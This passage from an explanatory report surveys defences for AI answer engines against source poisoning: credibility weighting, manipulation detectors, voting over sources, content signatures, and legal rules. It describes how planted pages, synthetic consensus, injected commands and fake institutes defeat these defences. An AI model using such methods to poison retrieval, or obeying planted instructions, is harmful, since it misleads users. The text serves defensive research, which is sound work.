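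The second study concludes that ruling parties are easier to target. In the United States, official sites supplied 10.3% of GPT-5's citations about the Republican Party and 86.8% of its citations about the four other parties. But three of those four are small, and outsiders probably write much less about them. For Claude and Gemini, most citations about the Republicans came from media and company sites, where planting a false story is not especially easy.

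Neither study tested an attack, and the categories are coarse. Scammers have put fake phone numbers on hacked government and university sites, so a high-barrier domain doesn't prove that the institution wrote the page.

The domain is still better evidence than a professional appearance. Mochizuki and Noguchi describe a system called AuthGR that scores pages partly from screenshots, using layout, design and density of advertisements. An attacker can copy all of these. In the Doppelganger propaganda operation, more than 700 fake news sites imitated the designs of real outlets. A score based on appearance would be as high for a good copy as for the original, and might be lower for a real local newspaper with a dated design and many advertisements. A copy can't use the original's domain, although people and classifiers can mistake a similar address for the real one.

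### Weighting sources by credibility

A search system can use the publisher's type to change the order of its results. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use a simple formula:

Score = similarity to the question × weight of the source type

They chose the weights by judgment: 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for governments, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content and 0.35 for unknown sources. Suppose the seller's blog post has a similarity of 0.90 to a question about the recall and the agency's notice has 0.65. The blog post ranks first until each similarity is multiplied by its source's weight, which gives the notice 0.585 and the blog post 0.45. But if the seller gets its site labelled as established news, the post scores 0.675 and ranks first again.

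In a test with ten health questions and 120 documents, weighting raised the share of relevant documents in the top five results from 48% to 72%. It was much less effective against ten planted documents, which took 16 of the 50 top-five places before weighting and 14 after. For two of the questions, they took more places after weighting. The test was also an easy one, because the planted documents were correctly labeled as user-generated or AI-generated. Documents with false labels were harder to suppress.

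Most of the difficulty therefore lies in assigning the right weight. *ReliableRAG* (2026) tests its method both with fixed credibility scores (10 for every Wikipedia document and 1 for every planted document) and with scores assigned by a model. Only the second test resembles real use, because an engine that could already identify the planted pages could delete them.

### Detecting manipulation in the text

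Another approach is to look for signs of manipulation in the page. Li, Shao and colleagues developed GEO Defender to detect pages rewritten to attract citations (*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, 2026). For each question, they took ten real pages and rewrote one with one of seven GEO methods. The engine then picked five pages to answer from, and the attack succeeded if the answer used the rewritten page as a source.

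GEO Defender works in two stages. A small ranking model learns from 36 examples to place honest pages above rewritten ones. The model that writes the answer then receives notes, compiled by another model from earlier successes and failures, on how to recognise manipulation. The table gives averages for five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The last column compares the use of untouched pages with their use when no page had been rewritten.

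| Defence | Attack success rate | Use of untouched pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Fixed warning to the model | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The filter failed because the rewritten pages read as naturally as the others. The warning helped most with GPT-5.5, where it cut the attack's success rate from 45.5% to 36.4%. But it also made the model rely less on sources in general, and its use of untouched pages fell from 89.7% to 71.7%.

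GEO Defender's result is impressive, but the "attacks" were rewritten pages that kept the facts of the originals, so they didn't have to contain anything false. An honest heater maker that hired a consultant to improve its safety page would look much like an attacker. The experiment counts every rewritten page as an attack, so it can't measure the false-positive rate for honest optimised pages. If, hypothetically, engines used the original page in 30% of answers, a fall to 6.2% would leave its owner far worse off than before the rewriting.

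Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, tried to detect planted falsehoods. Their detector gives each answer and its sources a trust score:

Trust = 0.40 × support + 0.35 × agreement + 0.25 × (1 − suspicion)

Support measures how well the retrieved documents back the answer, and agreement measures how consistent the documents are with each other. Suspicion rises with signs such as embedded commands or odd formatting, and very high suspicion lowers the score further. The detector flags anything that scores below 0.5.

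When a Llama model wrote the answers, the detector caught all 15 cases where the researchers had added a command to a document. It caught 8 of 15 with an added contradiction, 3 of 15 with misleading qualifiers, and none of the 15 with a swapped name or number. An answer engine needs nearly the reverse, because plausible false evidence worked far more often than hidden commands in the SearchGEO tests.

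The formula is also vulnerable to synthetic consensus, because support and agreement make up three quarters of the weight. If several planted pages back the same false answer, support and agreement might both be 0.9. With suspicion at 0.3, the answer would score 0.85 and pass easily.

False positives depended heavily on the model that wrote the answers. In a test that mixed the four kinds of tampering, the detector wrongly flagged none of about 85 clean cases with Llama but 21 to 23 with Qwen. Qwen's cautious phrasing lowered the support score. Setting a separate threshold for each model reduced the problem. On a second dataset, the detector was right 73% of the time, while flagging nothing would have been right 85% of the time. The detector added about 15 seconds to each question, which made the system about 17 times slower.

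### Letting sources vote

Robust aggregation limits the damage each planted page can do, on the assumption that some will get through. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had a model answer the question separately from each source or small group of sources. Software then combined the answers, for example by keeping only the keywords that appeared in enough of them. A planted page can spoil the answer based on it, but an instruction in it to ignore other pages can't affect the other answers, because the model writes those without seeing the planted page.

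This let the researchers prove, for some questions, that the final answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote on a limited number of pages, usually one in ten. On a set of questions about recent news, the method answered 71% correctly without an attack, and the proof covered 38% of the questions. The other correct answers might also survive an attack.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) looks for the largest group of sources whose separate answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are the same size, it chooses the one with higher-ranked search results. In one test with GPT-4o-mini, an injected instruction in the top result cut an undefended system's accuracy from 66.6% to 31.2%, while the defended system's accuracy fell from 66.0% to 59.6%. The main proof assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the sources, and it strictly holds only when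 there are many sources. If software could detect every contradiction, the method would withstand any minority of malicious sources.

Suppose an engine retrieves five pages about the heater recall, and every honest page gives the affected years as 2023 and 2024. If the seller controls one page, which gives only 2023, the correct answer wins by four votes to one. If the seller controls three such pages, the false answer wins by three to two, even though the voting rule is still working as designed.

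Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, measured how simple versions of both voting defences performed with small models and five retrieved passages:

| Planted sources among five | Vote if every honest source is right | Measured attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4–1 for the truth | 22.8% |
| Two | 3–2 for the truth | 51.9% |
| Three | 3–2 for the falsehood | 59.1% |

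Two planted sources did almost as well as three, even though the three honest sources outnumbered them. This is probably because planted pages all give the same answer, while some honest pages miss the point or disagree on details. If only two of the three honest pages mention the production years, the vote is tied. Xiang and colleagues allow for this by requiring useful honest sources to outnumber malicious ones, which is much stricter than requiring an honest majority.

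The attacker had three passages for each question, and all three reached the final five in 52.9% of cases. That figure is probably too high for the web, because the researchers put the passages straight into a shortlist of about 50. When the passages had to reach the shortlist through an ordinary search of the collection, the figure was 19.9%.

These guarantees assume a limited number of malicious pages, and synthetic consensus breaks that assumption. One person can write any number of pages, so the limit holds only if the search engine keeps enough of them out. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulates this problem with many reports that derive from one piece of evidence. In the simulation, a method that treats the reports as independent gets rapidly worse as the number of reports grows.

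Asking several AI models doesn't help if they all read the same pages. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), when every retrieved document was poisoned, models from three companies almost always agreed and were wrong 99% of the time.

Li, Guo and Xu instead treat close agreement between passages as a warning sign. Their CoordGuard software looks for groups of passages that closely resemble both the question and each other, and removes the most suspicious group. This cut the attack success rate from 57.6% to 16.7%. But it also removed passages for about 90% of ordinary questions, and accuracy without an attack fell from 32.8% to 19.2%. In most of the cases where it did harm, it had removed the only passages containing the answer.

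A more cautious setting removed passages for only 10% of ordinary questions and kept accuracy at 30.8%, but 32.5% of attacks succeeded. The trade-off is hard to avoid because an agency's notice and a manufacturer's statement about the same recall will also resemble each other.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature could provide better evidence of who wrote a page. The publisher's software computes a short fingerprint of the content and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which a certificate links to a name. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed this content and that nobody has changed the signed part since, but it doesn't show that the content is true.

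The best-known standard comes from an industry project, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it attaches a signed record to a file describing its origin, its edits and any use of AI. In 2023, Leica sold the first consumer camera that adds these records, and some image generators now add them too. Publishers don't have to use them, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them, so a missing record means very little.

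The standard also guarantees less than its name suggests. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) identifies only two security claims in the specification, that software can detect tampering with the record and that it can detect changes to certain parts of the file. In an example from *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), the same key signs two records for AI-generated images, one disclosing the use of AI and the other describing the image as a human edit. Both pass verification because the standard lets the signer leave out any mention of AI.

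Even an accurate record describes only how someone made the file. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out that the event in a picture and the caption below it still need independent confirmation.

C2PA currently does little for AI citations because it is mainly used for media files, and most web articles carry no C2PA record. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a standard for declaring where web content came from, what it derives from and how far a human oversaw it. Even if publishers adopted such a standard, their signatures wouldn't cover the new sentences an answer engine writes. The safety agency's signature on its notice would remain valid even if the engine misreported the production years. The engine would have to verify the signature, show the signer's name beside the citation and separately check that the notice supports the claim.

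Signatures would help most against impersonation. The seller could not sign as the safety agency without the agency's key, but it could set up a "Home Heating Institute", obtain a certificate in that name and sign its false page. It could also create three such institutes. To stop that, certificate issuers would have to find out who owns each organisation, and the engine would have to count organisations with the same owner as one source.

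### The browser padlock

For years, browsers displayed a padlock beside the web address to show that the connection was encrypted and that the site had a valid certificate for its domain. But in a 2017 survey by the security company PhishLabs, over 80% of respondents thought the green padlock meant that a site was legitimate or safe.

Phishers could get a padlock without deceiving the certificate issuer, because a basic certificate requires only proof of control over the domain, and a phisher who registers a lookalike address does control it. Free, automated certificates made this easier. PhishLabs found padlocks on about a quarter of phishing sites in late 2017 and on 49% a year later. As the share of phishing sites with padlocks moved closer to the share of honest sites with them, a padlock became weaker evidence that a site was honest.

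A stricter certificate, which displayed the company's legal name, didn't solve the problem. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll legally registered a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc., unrelated to the well-known payments company, and obtained a certificate in that name. Chrome moved the company name out of the address bar in 2019.

Google reported in 2023 that only 11% of participants in its study had correctly understood what the browser padlock icon meant, and that nearly all phishing sites used encrypted connections. Chrome replaced the padlock that September with a neutral settings icon. Encryption had become normal, so it made more sense to warn people when it was missing.

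A "verified source" badge on AI citations could easily fail in the same way. Users would probably take it to mean that the claim was true, and attackers would meet whatever standard it certified. Showing the publisher's name would be safer, because it would indicate only who published the source.

### Platform rules and law

Search companies already ban some of the methods behind source poisoning. Google's spam policies, which it expanded in 2024, prohibit mass-producing pages mainly to manipulate rankings, buying an expired domain to exploit its reputation, and placing third-party content on an established site to exploit that site's ranking. Google can demote offending pages or remove them from its results, which should also make them less likely to appear in its AI answers. The policies fit the fake think tank's mass-produced reports much better than they fit the heater seller, because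 one false statement on a company's own website isn't necessarily spam.

Consumer law is more useful there. False claims about a product's safety can already be illegal as deceptive advertising. A US Federal Trade Commission rule, in force since October 2024, bans fake reviews and prohibits companies from presenting review sites they control as independent. The rule covers the commercial form of synthetic consensus quite directly, but someone still has to find out who owns the sites, and the owner may be abroad.

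According to *AI Identity* (2026), Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 942 both require machine-readable disclosure that content is AI-generated, although California's law covers images, video and audio but not text. These disclosures don't show whether a claim is true, since an accurate recall notice may be AI-generated and a person may have written the seller's false denial.

### The cost to small publishers

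Most of these defences favour established publishers. In the weighting scheme described above, an unknown source gets a weight of 0.35, less than a blog or a forum post. A new local newspaper whose report has a similarity of 0.95 to the question would score 0.33, below a government page with a similarity of only 0.40, which would score 0.36. Mochizuki and colleagues put every self-run website in the lowest class, so an engineer who tests heaters professionally is classed with scammers.

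Official sources have their own interests too. Mochizuki and Noguchi note that a political party or a manufacturer may publish only what makes it look good, so answers about products should also cite independent reviews. An engine that relied on official sites would be hard for outsiders to poison, but it might also be slow to report faults that the manufacturer hadn't admitted.

Rules against manipulation can also hurt established publishers. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google's policy on third-party content unfairly demotes news sites that carry material from commercial partners. Such partnerships are a normal source of income for many publishers.

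An engine could use information about a publisher to decide how much confirmation a claim needs. It might repeat a new site's report that a heater overheats, while naming the site and adding that no other source has confirmed the report. It shouldn't rely on the same site for a bank's phone number, because the bank can supply that itself and a wrong number could cost the caller a lot of money.
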